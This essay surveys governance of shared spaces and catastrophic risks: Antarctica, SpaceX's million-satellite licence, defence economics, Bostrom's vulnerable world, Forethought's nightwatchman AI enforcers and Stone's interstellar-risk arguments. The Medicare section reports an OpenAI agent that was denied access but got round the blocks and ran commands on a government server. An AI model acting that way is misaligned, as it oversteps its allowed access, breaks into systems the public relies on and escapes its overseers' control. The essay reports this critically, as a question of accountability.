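States have governed Antarctica by a version of preservation by default for more than sixty years. By the 1950s seven countries had claimed parts of the continent, and the claims of Argentina, Britain and Chile overlapped. Twelve states signed the Antarctic Treaty in 1959 without settling the claims. Under Article IV, no country gives up its claim, no country may make a new one, and no activity there while the treaty is in force strengthens or weakens a claim. The treaty reserves the area south of 60°S for peaceful purposes, bans nuclear explosions, and lets the main members inspect one another's bases.

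Disagreement over mining came closer to ending the arrangement. In 1988, after years of negotiation, the members adopted a convention that would have allowed supervised mining. Australia and France refused to join it, and in 1991 the members agreed on a protocol that bans all mining. From 2048 any member with a vote can request a conference to review how the protocol is working, although lifting the ban would need very broad agreement.

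The treaty was easier to agree on than one for the whole Earth would be. Antarctica has research stations but no native population, so nobody had to give up a home, and mining under the ice would probably have lost money. The ban might not last if mining became very profitable.

Decisions also need the consent of every state with a vote, and states that joined later earn a vote only by doing substantial research in Antarctica. Consensus protects each voting member from changes it can't accept, but lets any one of them block changes that nearly all the others want. In 2022, for example, China blocked special protection for emperor penguins. If the four cooling parties needed consensus to start, a fifth that wanted no cooling could prevent any. The treaty also has no power over what the rest of the world does to Antarctica, where ice is melting because of emissions from countries thousands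 of kilometres away.

### A million satellites

No international agreement limits how many satellites companies may launch into orbit around Earth. Vibration's *Satellites : qui décide de la limite à ne pas dépasser dans l'espace ?* (2026) explains that each state authorises its own companies, as the Outer Space Treaty of 1967 requires. On 25 November 2026 the Federal Communications Commission (FCC), which licenses American satellites, approved SpaceX's plan for up to a million satellites carrying AI data centres. About 16,000 working satellites now orbit Earth, according to KSL's *US authorizes SpaceX to deploy 1 million satellites for AI data centers*.

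SpaceX's *Consolidated Opposition to Petitions and Response to Comments* (2026) argues for the constellation, which the company calls Starmind. Computers in orbit would run on sunlight, sparing land and power grids on Earth. The satellites would occupy only 0.005% of the space between 500 and 2,000 km up, and SpaceX asks for no exclusive right to any orbit. It also aims to make them slightly too faint to see with the naked eye, the limit that astronomers' organisations recommend.

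In The Asian Age's *Musk Gets Nod for 1 Million Satellites*, an astronomer predicts that hundreds of SpaceX's planned satellites, each 75 metres wide, would be above the horizon wherever a person stands, and brighter than any star in the early evening. The American Astronomical Society asked the FCC to refuse the licence. IBTimes UK's *Elon Musk's SpaceX Plan for 1 Million Satellites Could Waste Taxpayer Dollars* (2026) reports that the society also worries about radio interference and waste heat from the satellites' computers, which would make faint objects harder for infrared telescopes to detect. The society credits SpaceX with making its earlier Starlink satellites less disruptive, but objects that the new licence doesn't formally require the company to coordinate with astronomers.

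The FCC declined to add conditions on the satellites' brightness. According to Lo Nostro and Miorelli's *A million satellites?*, it said that protecting optical astronomy falls largely outside its rules and that SpaceX's promise to work with the National Science Foundation was enough. Their brightness will therefore depend mostly on SpaceX. University College London researchers estimated that a million satellites could raise emissions from launches and re-entries to between 70 and 150 times today's level. The FCC replied that launch emissions were also outside its remit and that harm from satellites burning up in the atmosphere was speculative.

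SpaceX had argued that the main US environmental law does not cover operations in space. A federal appeals court had already upheld an earlier SpaceX licence, in an opinion by Judge Rao (2024), after the International Dark-Sky Association challenged the lack of an environmental review. The astronomers say that no other licensing agency can address their concerns. If they are right, nobody in the US government is responsible for deciding how bright the night sky should be, and its brightness depends on licences issued for other purposes. In July 2026 the FCC had used similar reasoning to approve a test satellite with a mirror that shines sunlight onto the ground at night (Astronomy, *FCC approves Reflect Orbital filing for mirror in space*, 2026).

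Satellites cost far more than reflective particles for cooling, but they raise much the same problem. People in Chile, home to some of the world's largest telescopes, would live under the same satellites and have no vote on the FCC. A country that wants a dark sky can refuse to license satellites, but it can't remove those licensed elsewhere, so the most permissive regulator determines how many there are for everyone. An opinion piece in Common Dreams calls the approval an enclosure of the commons. SpaceX responds that orbit has room for several competing systems of the same size. This addresses the concerns of rivals who want an orbit, but each further system makes the sky worse for astronomers.

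The European Southern Observatory has suggested a limit of 100,000 satellites, all of them faint, according to Bug's *Svi žele u nisku Zemljinu orbitu, nitko njome ne upravlja globalno*. Under the FCC's deadlines, SpaceX must have 100,000 of its own satellites in orbit by November 2035 and the full million by November 2040, or lose its authorisation. The deadlines keep companies from holding licences they don't use, but here they also require SpaceX to reach the observatory's suggested limit.

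The full constellation may never fly. SpaceX has told investors that orbital data centres rely on unproven technology and may not be commercially viable, and it has launched only about a quarter of the 42,000 Starlink satellites it once sought permission for. It also needs further approval. IBTimes UK's *Donald Trump's FCC Clears Elon Musk's Million-Satellite Plan Despite Concerns Over Collisions* (2026) reports that the company must submit a final plan for limiting debris before it places satellites above 600 km. Every satellite in the sample layout SpaceX gave the FCC in March would fly higher than that. The FCC could still refuse approval over the risk of collisions, but it has said that the view from the ground is largely outside its rules.

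## Security against weapons and rogue agents

Ana's legal title does little to protect her planet if Carl arrives with a fleet and no court can stop him. A commenter on *On Owning Galaxies* thinks property rights might survive the arrival of superintelligence, because future AIs may follow the specifications their makers wrote instead of redistributing everyone's wealth. Even then, somebody has to defend the shares. Whether holders can do this alone depends on how hard attacking is compared with defending.

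Varian's *System Reliability and Free Riding* models a contest in which the defender's chance of success depends on how far her effort exceeds the attacker's. Suppose the planet is worth 100 to both Ana and Carl, and each unit of defence costs her 1. If a unit of attack costs Carl 2, Ana builds just enough defence to keep him from attacking. If it costs him only 0.5, Ana has to defend herself as hard as she can, and Carl attacks anyway. The same happens if a unit of attack costs Carl 2 but he values the planet at 400, because the outcome depends on each side's cost relative to the value it places on the planet.

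A situation is defence-dominant when holding territory is much easier than conquering it. Holders can then guard their own borders without much help. If attacking is easy, they need allies, and the allies have to agree on who pays and whose quarrels they will join.

When attacking is easy, wars can also start that neither side wants. Bostrom (2019) gives a Cold War example in *The Vulnerable World Hypothesis*. By the mid-1960s each superpower could retaliate after a surprise attack, partly because neither could find the other's missile submarines. If submarines had instead been easy to track and missile launches hard to detect, whoever struck first would have suffered fairly little damage, so each side would have had a reason to strike before the other did.

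Forethought points out that even strong borders would not stop vacuum decay or wasteful races for unclaimed territory. Such borders would also keep out anyone who wanted to rescue the victims of a cruel territory holder.

### The least careful holder

When holders do need to protect one another, their difficulties depend on how their efforts combine. The economist Jack Hirshleifer distinguished three cases in 1983, which Varian illustrates with a city's walls:

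| How efforts combine | The city's defences | Security example | Who sets the level if all decide alone |
|---|---|---|---|
| Total effort | One wall, as strong as everyone's work added together | Patrols | Whoever gains most for the cost |
| Weakest link | One wall, as good as its lowest stretch | Containing rogue agents | Whoever gains least for the cost |
| Best shot | Several walls, of which only the highest matters | Inventing a defence | Whoever gains most for the cost |

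Patrols add up, because every hour that one holder spends watching a route is an hour the others can rely on. When someone invents a vaccine against an engineered plague, everyone can copy the best version, so worse ones add nothing. Every holder has to contain rogue agents, meaning people or AIs that nobody controls, because if a self-copying AI escapes from one share, the other holders aren't protected by having locked up their own.

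In Varian's model, one holder does all the work in the total-effort and best-shot cases while the rest free-ride. In the weakest-link case, nobody can free-ride, because anyone who slacks lowers their own protection too. If all holders have the same costs and benefits, they can reach the best level of care without a binding agreement, but they can also get stuck at a lower one, because being more careful than the least careful holder adds no protection. Harrison and Hirshleifer (1989) tested the theory in *An Experimental Evaluation of Weakest Link/Best Shot Models of Public Goods* and found that, as it predicts, people free-rode least on weakest-link goods and most on best-shot goods.

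But holders are unlikely to have equal costs. Suppose containment is worth 2√*x* to each of a hundred holders, where *x* is the lowest level of care any of them takes. A unit of care costs 1 for ninety-nine of them, so each would like a level of 1. Carl runs huge numbers of experimental AIs, so a unit costs him 10 and he stops at 0.01. Everyone then gets protection worth 0.2 instead of 2.

The others could pay Carl to be more careful. The best level of care for all hundred together is about 0.84. At that level, each of the other ninety-nine is better off by 0.8 and Carl is worse off by nearly 7, so together they could easily compensate him. But none of them gains enough to compensate him alone, and each would rather let the other ninety-eight pay.

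Dividing the universe among more holders tends to weaken containment unless they can enforce a minimum level of care. In Varian's model, a larger group is more likely to include someone with higher costs, which reduces provision of a weakest-link good such as containment. It is also more likely to include someone with lower costs, but that only increases provision of total-effort goods.

In *Weak Links in the Theory of Weakest-Link Public Goods*, Brooks objects to Hirshleifer's main example of a weakest link, in which people on a low-lying island each build part of a dyke and the sea floods them all through the lowest part. Brooks points out that residents can build dykes around their own land. Suppose Ana and Ben each own half of a square island. Ana can enclose her half with a dyke three times as long as one side of the island and stay dry whatever Ben does. Ben can then use her inner wall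 and build only two side lengths. Together they build five side lengths, when four would have protected the whole island. Cooperating would save them work, but neither needs it to stay dry.

In a defence-dominant universe, a holder can similarly keep out an invading fleet, however badly her neighbours defend themselves. But her safety from anything her own defences can't stop still depends on the least careful holder.

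Courts could make careless holders pay for the harm they cause. Varian finds that full compensation for every failure doesn't work well when security depends on the least careful holder, because holders who expect compensation have no reason to be careful. Charging only holders who fall below a set standard of care works better. But somebody has to discover the failure and trace it to the right holder, and that holder has to be able to pay.

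### An AI agent in a Medicare portal

In June 2026 an AI agent run by OpenAI broke into a statistics portal of Medicare, Australia's public health insurance scheme. Information Age's *Inside OpenAI's Medicare breach* (2026) draws on emails and text messages that the government tabled in parliament. OpenAI was using the agent internally, without the safeguards its public models usually have, and had asked it to research medical spending. Early on 19 June, Australian time, the agent tried and failed to get non-public data from another health agency, then turned to the Medicare portal.

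The agent found a way to run commands on the server through its public reporting page without a password. It read parts of internal program files and settings, obtained a list of files, and created a small test file on the server. Prime Minister Anthony Albanese said the agent was denied access to the portal but found a way around the blocks.

The agent did little damage. OpenAI found no evidence that the agent had seen patient records, and Cyprus Mail's *OpenAI agent hacks Australian government health portal* (2026) reports that the portal held only aggregated data on healthcare use. Information Age's *OpenAI agent hacks Medicare web portal* reports that the deputy prime minister called the impact relatively minor. It also describes the portal as an old system and says the government wants to move its data somewhere better protected.

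The Australian government did not notice the breach until OpenAI reported it. OpenAI's security team had recorded it by 12 August, during a review of billions of test and training runs. On 10 September, 83 days after the breach, the company emailed an address meant for security tips from the public. Officials found the email the next day and confirmed the vulnerability on 15 September, but the prime minister's office did not hear of it until nine days after the email arrived. In ITPro's *Australian prime minister says OpenAI took 'way too long'*, OpenAI says it delayed because it was validating and investigating the facts.

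OpenAI and Anthropic acknowledged to parliament that they could choose whether to report breaches like OpenAI's, according to The Standard's *Australia to mandate AI breach reporting, create regulator after OpenAI breach*. Both said they would welcome a law requiring them to report. The Australian government plans to introduce one in 2027, along with a regulator that can impose large penalties, and is considering changes to criminal law for serious misconduct.

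These measures could make companies more careful. They suit a case like this one, in which the victim recovered and the company responsible was easy to identify and able to pay. They are much less useful against an attacker who is willing to die, or when an attack leaves nobody to collect the fine.

### Stopping people whom punishment doesn't deter

Bostrom compares invention to drawing balls from an urn, without being able to put any back, since we can't uninvent a technology. Most balls drawn so far have been white (helpful inventions) or grey (mixed blessings). A black ball would be a technology that by default destroys the civilisation that invents it.

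He imagines that anyone could set off a nuclear explosion with some glass, a piece of metal and a battery. Governments might ban nuclear physics, but the secret would leak or someone would rediscover it. They could confiscate glass, but pieces would lie around for years. Among billions of people, some would destroy a city out of hatred, delusion or curiosity.

The vulnerable world hypothesis is that continued technological development will at some point make the devastation of civilisation extremely likely, unless the world sufficiently leaves what Bostrom calls the semi-anarchic default condition. In this condition:

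1. States can't reliably prevent individuals and small groups from breaking the law.
2. The world has no reliable way to solve global coordination problems, especially when countries' vital security is at stake.
3. People have many different motives, and a few would destroy civilisation even at great cost to themselves. Bostrom calls these few the apocalyptic residual.

He defines devastation as anything at least as bad as the death of 15% of the world's population, or a drop in world GDP of more than half that lasts over a decade. He leaves open whether the hypothesis is true, but thinks it would be unreasonable to be confident that it is false.

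Bostrom doesn't rely on deterrence because members of the apocalyptic residual would act even if they were certain to get caught. He suggests that halving their number might lower this kind of risk by only 5% or 10%. We don't know whether the next weapon would let one person kill a million people or everyone alive, and for many possible weapons, half as many attackers would still be more than enough to cause a catastrophe. Developing protective technologies before dangerous ones can give us more time, but it doesn't solve the problem if attack still has the advantage when technology is fully mature.

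That leaves preventive policing, which means intercepting people while they are still preparing an attack. In Bostrom's most intensive version, everyone wears a "freedom tag" around the neck, with cameras and microphones that AI monitors continuously. If the AI detects something suspicious, it alerts a human officer, who can question the wearer or send the police. Bostrom estimates that the system would cost $140 per person per year, which is less than 1% of world GDP.

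Every country would have to take part. If one person with an engineered virus could kill billions, a single state that refused to monitor its citizens would endanger all the others, even if it refused out of respect for their privacy. Bostrom therefore also wants global governance strong enough to compel such a state. He also worries that a blogger might explain how to misuse a new laboratory result within days of its publication. Governments could build the system in advance and leave it mostly unused, though he grants that even an idle system makes oppression more likely.

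Bostrom's own paper raises many of the strongest objections to his plan. Surveillance could protect dictators from rebellion and let an intolerant majority suppress unpopular ways of life. A world government captured by a bad ideology might never allow anyone to try an alternative. In *Vulnerable world hypothesis*, Hanson (2018) doubts that technology is making the world more vulnerable to such attacks and warns against relying too heavily on governance. The essay *Enlightenment values in a vulnerable world* criticises Bostrom's plan as a one-size-fits-all antidote. A commenter on the essay replies that Bostrom would agree that surveillance and totalitarianism are dangerous.

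Bostrom says only that the case for these powers grows with the probability that the hypothesis is true. He does not weigh that case against the drawbacks. Someone who thinks a permanent worldwide tyranny is more likely than a black ball, and about as bad, could accept every step of his argument and still oppose the freedom tag. The choice would be easier if an enforcer could stop only the few acts that threaten everyone.

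### A nightwatchman on every probe

Forethought proposes an enforcer of this kind for a settled universe. The enforcer is named after Robert Nozick's nightwatchman state, a government that only protects people and their property and enforces contracts. The proposal develops a passing suggestion in a supplement to *AI 2040 Plan A*.

On Earth, police can usually arrest a criminal after the crime. If an aggressor conquers a distant galaxy, its neighbours may need millions of years to find out and prepare a response. Each neighbour has little reason to put large resources into an expedition when it could strengthen its own defences instead. A footnote to the Forethought essay credits Kevin Kohler with observing that past empires held together when messages took up to about three months, roughly the sailing time from England to Australia. A message to the Andromeda galaxy would take about 2.5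 million years at light speed, though nobody knows how quickly control weakens as the delay grows.

Distance also makes it hard to enforce contracts. In the essay's example, Earl on Earth devotes resources to hedonium, matter arranged to produce as much happiness as possible. In return, Andy in Andromeda promises to run copies of Earl. From outside, a computer full of Earls looks much like a computer running hedonium, so Earl can't easily check. If he learns after two million years that Andy cheated, he can stop making hedonium, but Andy has already had two million years of it. Andy's other trading partners may take even longer to hear that he cheated.

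Forethought therefore wants enforcement to be local and to happen before the damage is done. Every probe leaving the solar system would have to carry a nightwatchman, a superintelligent enforcer of a short universal code. The code would protect property rights and forbid anyone to destroy the universe or create astronomical suffering. If Earl and Andy wished, the nightwatchmen in their two galaxies could also enforce their contract. Andy's nightwatchman would check that he was running the copies and make him keep his promise, without waiting for Earl to complain.

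Forethought concedes that the requirement is slightly stricter than necessary, because slow probes and probes that can't copy themselves pose no threat. But nobody yet knows exactly which probes could win a race for territory or set off a universal catastrophe, and the enforcers have to be ready before the first of these leaves. A nightwatchman sent later might never catch up. If a probe leaves at 99% of the speed of light and a pursuer sets out ten years later at 99.9%, the probe starts with a lead of 9.9 light-years. The pursuer gains only 0.009 light-years a year, so it needs 1,100 years to close the gap. By then the probe could have settled many stars and built defences around them.

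After arriving, the nightwatchman would have to stay more powerful than anyone else in the colony. It would monitor the growth of industry and ensure that any new superintelligence either shared its aims or could not interfere with it. The nightwatchman, or a delegate it trusted, would also need to audit how people used computing power and other resources. Forethought thinks the nightwatchman might have to watch every large industrial facility in the star system, but hopes it could leave individuals alone, unlike Bostrom's freedom tags. Monitoring could be stricter for a ban on causing vacuum decay, which must never be broken, than for a tax for moral public goods, which a few people could escape without much harm.

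The nightwatchman would also let a probe leave the star system only if the probe carried a copy of the nightwatchman and its launch followed the rules against wasteful racing. Each new colony would therefore start with an enforcer and pass a copy on to the colonies it founded.

Having the same enforcer everywhere would turn what Hirshleifer calls a weakest-link problem into something closer to a best-shot problem. A careless holder in a remote galaxy would no longer set the level of protection for everyone. People would need to produce one very good design and copy it. The design would have to be extremely reliable, because Forethought wants the expected number of failures across the whole future to be far below one.

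The nightwatchmen would accept changes to their rules from legitimate authorities. Everyone might vote to forbid something new, or a scientist might discover another way to destroy the universe, which every nightwatchman would then need to watch for. These updates could travel no faster than light, so a prohibition adopted on Earth would take about 2.5 million years to reach Andromeda. As the universe expands, the most distant settlements will eventually receive no updates at all. Forethought expects few updates about new dangers, because people will probably have learned most of the relevant physics before they leave the solar system. It also suggests delaying expansion until technology is nearly mature.

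The nightwatchmen could eventually switch themselves off. Forethought suggests waiting until people have settled every reachable star system and, ideally, until the expansion of the universe has carried the galaxies too far apart to affect one another, so that a disaster in one could not spread to the rest. On some plausible theories of cosmology, the vast majority of lives come after that point, so only a small fraction of people would live under surveillance. But switching off would leave nobody to stop a galaxy's rulers from torturing its inhabitants.

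### What could go wrong with the nightwatchmen

Forethought's first worry is that the code would lock in its authors' mistakes. A broad code that is hard to change could block moral progress, and most people are glad that no past government made its laws permanent. But rogue actors could find loopholes in a narrow code or rewrite one that is easy to change. Forethought still thinks the proposal may involve close to the least lock-in needed to avoid catastrophe, and considers it less restrictive than letting one wise AI make every important decision in each star system.

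Identical nightwatchmen would all share any flaw. Because they would be the most powerful force in every settled star system, a single bug could be disastrous everywhere at once. Using different designs would reduce this danger, but each additional design would increase the chance that at least one is faulty.

Suppose each enforcer design has an independent 1% chance of a serious flaw. If every star system uses the same design, the chance that all of them have a flawed enforcer is 1%. With ten designs, each used in a tenth of the systems, the chance that at least one is flawed rises to 9.6%, but the chance that all ten are flawed is negligible. If a flaw lets someone set off vacuum decay, using ten designs is almost ten times as dangerous, because one failure destroys everything. If a flaw turns the enforcer into a tyrant, the expected number of victims is the same with one design or ten,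 but ten designs make it almost certain that some people stay free. The better choice depends on which kind of failure people fear more.

Some people would also think the future worth less if they had to live under a nightwatchman, even a well-behaved one. Moving to another galaxy to escape all government wouldn't help, because the nightwatchman would already be there. Forethought accepts that the proposal is incompatible with some ideas of freedom, self-determination and privacy. A narrow code would answer part of this objection by letting people otherwise govern themselves as they liked, but they still could never refuse the enforcer.

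Forethought would not trust any present government with such power, because surveillance built to catch terrorists can also find dissidents. It would probably oppose the nightwatchman unless there were strong guarantees that the system would enforce only the narrow code. It thinks such guarantees will likely become possible through provably secure AI and ways to check for a forbidden activity without revealing everything else.

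A proof of this kind can show that a system follows its rules as written, but people still have to write rules that match their intentions. It is fairly easy to specify that no probe may leave without a copy of the nightwatchman, but much harder to define how much and what kind of suffering the code forbids. A vague definition could give very broad power to an enforcer with a narrow remit.

People would also have to prevent early launches. If Carl sent out a fast probe without a nightwatchman while the others were still debating the code, they might not be able to catch it. Governments on Earth would have to stop him because no nightwatchman would exist yet, and a single government that let him launch could defeat the plan. Forethought expects people to recognise the danger before the first probes leave, but says this isn't guaranteed.

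## How much existential risk to accept

Carl wants to run a physics experiment that would double the energy every holder can draw from their stars. It also has some chance of destroying the universe. Ana can't use her share to avoid that risk, because she and Carl live in the same universe.

The holders might agree on every fact and still disagree about whether to run the experiment. Someone who thinks twice the energy is twice as good would accept up to a 50% chance of destruction. Someone whose satisfaction grows with the square root of her resources would be only 41% better off with twice as much, so she would accept up to 29%. Someone who already has nearly everything he wants, and would be only 0.1% better off, would accept about 0.1%. Diminishing returns make people easier to satisfy with a share, but also less willing to risk it for more. Any level of risk the holders settle on will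 be too high for some and too low for others.

Carl will take far too much risk if the benefits go only to him. Suppose a million holders each value their future at 1, and an experiment would bring Carl 0.01. If he considers only his own future, he goes ahead whenever the chance of disaster is below 1%. But the expected loss to all the holders outweighs his gain once that chance exceeds one in 100 million. The holders could charge him in advance for the risk, but they would first have to agree on how large it is.

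### Catastrophes that cross every border

Jordan Stone (2025) argues in *Interstellar travel will probably doom the long-term future* that spreading across the galaxy would eventually make humanity less safe. People often recommend settling space as insurance, since a colony on Mars would survive an asteroid that destroyed Earth. Distance also protects settlers from eruptions and nuclear wars, but not from a disaster that keeps spreading.

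Self-replicating machines require the least speculative physics. A probe could mine asteroids to build copies of itself and send them to other stars, and the machines could attack every planet that shows signs of technology. No known law of physics forbids this, though the machines might lose to a well-defended planet.

Strange matter is a hypothetical substance more stable than ordinary matter. It may form when something, perhaps a collision between neutron stars, squeezes protons and neutrons so hard that they dissolve into quarks. A droplet of it might convert whatever it touched into more strange matter. Stone thinks an advanced civilisation could probably contain the damage, perhaps by pushing the droplets away with gravitational waves.

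Vacuum decay is possible only if empty space is not in its most stable state, which physicists have not settled. Even then, it is extremely unlikely to happen by itself, but someone might trigger it by concentrating enough energy in a tiny volume. The decay would spread as a bubble expanding at the speed of light, so nobody could see it coming.

| Catastrophe | Stone's chance that it is possible | Stone's chance that it would end a galactic civilisation |
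|---|---|---|
| Self-replicating machines | 100% | 75% |
| Strange matter | 20% | 80% |
| Vacuum decay | 50% | 100% |

If these guesses are independent, there is about a 90% chance that at least one of the three is both possible and fatal. Without the self-replicating machines, the chance is 58%. Stone also gives a 10% chance to each of several stranger possibilities, such as altering the constants of nature, but says a conservative guess would be nearer 1%. Stone thinks the full list probably contains less than half of the real dangers, much as an ancient Roman could not have listed the dangers of AI.

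### A billion small chances

Suppose people settle a billion star systems, and each has an independent one-in-a-billion chance per century of causing a disaster that kills everyone. A single system with those odds would last 100 billion years on average. But the chance that none of the billion causes a disaster in a given century is

(1 − 1/1,000,000,000)^1,000,000,000 ≈ 37%

so the chance of disaster is 63% per century. The chance of surviving ten centuries is about 1 in 22,000.

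To keep the total below 1% per century, each system's chance has to be below about one in 100 billion. A civilisation that hopes to last needs an even lower total, because at 1% per century it has only an even chance of surviving 7,000 years. The philosopher Toby Ord, commenting on Stone's essay, points out that indefinite survival requires the risk to keep falling. If the risk starts at 1% and halves every century, the chance of disaster over all future time is just under 2%.

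Ord also offers a simple model of when settling more planets stops reducing extinction risk. Each planet has a 10% chance per century of destroying itself and a one-in-a-million chance of destroying all the others too. Survivors can resettle a dead planet. With one planet, humanity has about a 10% chance of dying out each century. With two, the chance is about 1%, and with six it is about seven in a million. After that, each additional planet increases the risk, which reaches 63% with a million planets.

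Nobody has much reason to stop at six planets, because whoever settles the seventh gets a whole planet and adds only about one in a million to everyone's risk. Ord suspects that the risk depends more on the number of independently governed systems than on the number of people, because a well-governed system can restrain its most irresponsible citizen. If he is right, dividing the same stars among more self-governing holders makes everyone less safe, even if the new holders are no more reckless than the old ones.

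### Replies to Stone

Lukas Finnveden disputed most of the entries on Stone's list on which he had an opinion. He argued that an advanced civilisation could probably find and destroy hostile self-replicating machines before they became powerful enough to threaten it, and that societal collapse, also on the list, doesn't automatically spread from one star to the next. Stone counts hostile superintelligences and aliens as galactic dangers on the grounds that attack will eventually beat defence, but Finnveden thinks defence is more likely to have the advantage. An attacker has to concentrate a lot of energy on a tiny, very distant target, which the defender can keep moving unpredictably. Finnveden isn't very confident in this argument, and it doesn't apply to vacuum decay.

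Stone and Finnveden disagree about whether people could cause vacuum decay. Stone's 50% figure draws on a survey about whether decay is possible in principle, and the respondents thought it much less likely that anyone could trigger it. Stone answered that sufficiently advanced technology can bring about anything the laws of physics permit. Finnveden's counterexample is a black hole of 10¹⁰⁰ kilograms. Physicists can predict how it would behave, but nobody could build one, because the observable universe contains only about 10⁵³ kilograms of matter.

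Another commenter objected that the chances are less independent than Stone assumes. If vacuum decay is impossible, a trillion careless laboratories can't cause it. If there is a 50% chance that physics permits it, the chance of dying from it can't exceed 50%, however many systems people settle. Each century without a disaster is also some evidence that there was never any danger. Stone replied that a civilisation would need to distinguish a coin that always lands heads from one that lands heads 99.9999999% of the time. People in a billion systems would learn which coin they had within a few centuries, but they would have to risk everyone's lives to find out.

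Several critics expect people to solve the problem before it arises. AI monitors could travel with settlers and stop them from doing anything that endangers everyone, much like Forethought's nightwatchman. Finnveden thinks interstellar settlement is slow and difficult enough that very capable AIs will have plenty of time to design such a system first. Stone mostly agrees but worries that someone will launch a mission too early. Stone also explains that "probably" in the title meant just over 50%. If the monitors work, settlers in the billion systems will follow a common rule on dangerous experiments instead of deciding independently, so the calculation no longer applies.

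Jelle Donders suggested that some settlers could outrun a disaster. If probes leave in opposite directions at nearly the speed of light, the distance between them grows at nearly twice that speed, so perhaps no single disaster could reach them all. Dan Keys pointed out that relative speeds don't add up this way. Two probes that leave Earth in opposite directions at 70% of the speed of light move at 94% of it relative to each other, not 140%. A bubble that starts at one can therefore still catch the other, unless the expansion of the universe separates them first, which Keys estimated would take about 20 billion years.

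Donders then pictured the survivors as a thin shell of ships flying ahead of the bubble. A fleet with a lead of 100 light-years, travelling at 99% of the speed of light, would have 10,000 years before the bubble reached it. A holder can get some private protection this way. But since the bubble gives no warning, the fleet has to start fleeing before a bubble forms, and it loses part of its lead whenever it stops to refuel.

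### Stone's plans and their costs

In a follow-up, *What to do in a vulnerable universe*, Stone (2026) argues that a galactic catastrophe becomes inevitable when there are many actors, each is powerful enough to cause one, and they decide independently. Changing any one of these conditions would greatly reduce the danger.

One plan limits power by capping how much anyone may own. If triggering vacuum decay takes the energy of a hundred stars, no holder may control that many. The cap would rule out giving each person a galaxy. Holders might combine their resources, so somebody would have to watch for alliances. But an enforcer strong enough to break up an alliance could cause the catastrophe itself. The holders could instead police one another, but a few might decide the cap was foolish and pool their stars anyway. A cap also would not restrict weapons that need little energy, such as a self-replicating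 probe.

Another plan would make a billion star systems behave more like one by putting the same AI in charge of each and sending it updates from a central authority. This would reduce variety, and a flaw in the AI or a corrupt central authority could affect everyone. Stone thinks the problem may partly solve itself if advanced civilisations tend to reach the same moral conclusions. They would only have to agree not to risk everyone's destruction, and could still disagree about religion or animals, but a single dissenter on that point could destroy everyone.

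People could also keep the number of actors small by staying near the sun and sending out only machines that harvest energy. Or they could live in virtual worlds from which nobody can affect anything outside. Each holder could still design their own world, but would own computing power instead of stars. That wouldn't protect anyone from aliens, it would disappoint anyone who wants a physical forest, and it would be a disaster if simulated people turned out to have no experiences.

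Stone doesn't choose among the plans, and gives the underlying danger a probability of anywhere from 20% to 70%, depending on the day.

### The unilateralist's curse

Someone who causes a galactic catastrophe might mean well. Stone thinks the most likely motive is a wish to end suffering on an astronomical scale. Others might go ahead with a dangerous experiment because they believe it is safe.

Suppose five holders can each run Carl's experiment. All five care only about the common good, and the experiment is in fact too dangerous. Each studies it independently and has a 10% chance of wrongly judging it safe. Since one mistake is enough, the chance that somebody runs it is

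1 − (1 − 0.1)⁵ ≈ 41%

With twenty holders, it is 88%. Bostrom, Douglas and Sandberg (2016) call this the unilateralist's curse in *The Unilateralist's Curse and the Case for a Principle of Conformity*. When any member of a group can act alone, the most optimistic member makes the decision, and in a larger group that member is likely to be further from the truth. Armstrong (2016), in *Response to the Unilateralist's Curse*, starts from a similar problem at auctions, where the winner may have paid too much, since everyone else thought the item was worth less.

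Bostrom and colleagues give the example of Thomas Austin, a landowner who brought a dozen or two European rabbits to Australia in 1859. Many people could have done the same. Austin expected the rabbits to do little harm and provide some hunting, but their descendants destroyed large areas of farmland.

A holder can correct for the curse without talking to anyone, by asking what it would mean if all the others had decided against the experiment. In one of the paper's models, a lone decision-maker should act whenever she estimates a positive net benefit, but if four people could act, each should do so only when the estimated net benefit is at least as large as the typical error in such estimates.

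The group could also let one member decide for everyone. Even an arbitrary choice, such as the tallest member, would cut the chance of a mistake from 41% to 10%. A majority vote would cut it to about 0.9%, because three of the five would have to make the same mistake. These figures assume that the holders' mistakes are independent. If all five ask the same superintelligence for advice and trust its answer, they will all be right or all be wrong, so a vote adds no protection.

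The curse also applies to vetoes. Suppose a project would protect everyone but needs the consent of all five holders. If each has a 10% chance of wrongly judging it harmful, there is a 41% chance that at least one blocks it. A rule that lets any holder veto a dangerous experiment would therefore also block many useful precautions.

*The Unilateralist's "Curse" Is Mostly Good* quotes the original paper's concession that unilateral action may have done more good than harm in the past. Daniel Ellsberg, for example, leaked the Pentagon Papers about the Vietnam War, although most colleagues with access to them presumably thought he shouldn't. Bostrom and colleagues reply that people may remember the successes better, and that past societies may have been so deferential that they benefited from a little more defiance. The historical record also contains only mistakes that somebody survived, such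 as the release of rabbits in Australia, which could put up fences against them. That makes it a poor guide to experiments that could kill everyone, for instance by triggering vacuum decay, which nobody could contain.

### What waiting costs

Holders who can't agree on a risk might postpone the decision until they know more. But a delay also applies to everyone, and some people lose much more from it than others.

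Nautilus' *Why We Should Think Twice About Colonizing Space* cites the astrobiologist Milan Ćirković's estimate that settling the local supercluster of galaxies would allow about 10⁴⁶ people to live each century. If settlement could last a billion years, waiting a century would lose one ten-millionth of the lives possible over that time. Someone who wants as many good lives as possible should therefore accept the wait if it lowers the chance of losing everything by more than one in ten million. But Ana may want to see another star before she dies, and waiting a century would mean she never goes.

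Staying in one place is dangerous too. In Ord's model, a civilisation that spends a century on one planet has a 10% chance of dying out, but spreading to six planets would almost remove that danger. Pausing after a few settlements would be much safer than pausing before the first. Settlement may take a long time anyway. *Should we colonize (interstellar) space?* cites an estimate that building a Mars colony able to feed a million people would take at least a century. According to Stone, the median forecast on the prediction site Metaculus puts the first interstellar mission in 2248. Superintelligence could make both happen much sooner.

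Nautilus' *Why Colonizing the Galaxy Is the Highest Good* recommends leaving the final decision to later generations, who will understand the choice better. That works only if they are at least as well-meaning as people today. *The expected value of extinction risk reduction is positive* warns that the worst futures are probably those controlled by indifferent or malicious agents, who would make worse decisions than we would. Caution may also outlast the danger. *Space colonization remains the only long-term option for humanity*, a reply to Phil Torres's warnings about conflict and suffering in space, expresses concern that people will take such warnings too seriously and delay or prevent human flourishing.

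Stone would ban interstellar travel until people have worked out how to govern a galaxy. Like the nightwatchman plan, the ban would fail if a single fast probe got away. A slow early mission would do less damage, because a later, faster one could overtake it and invite its crew to accept the common rules.

### The pace of AI development

AI companies and governments already face a similar choice about how fast to build more capable AI. In *We Must Pace the Frontier*, Amodei (2026), the chief executive of Anthropic, calls for slower improvement so that safety work can keep up. He also describes the harm that delay can do, using the example of his father, who died of a disease that doctors learned to cure a few years later.

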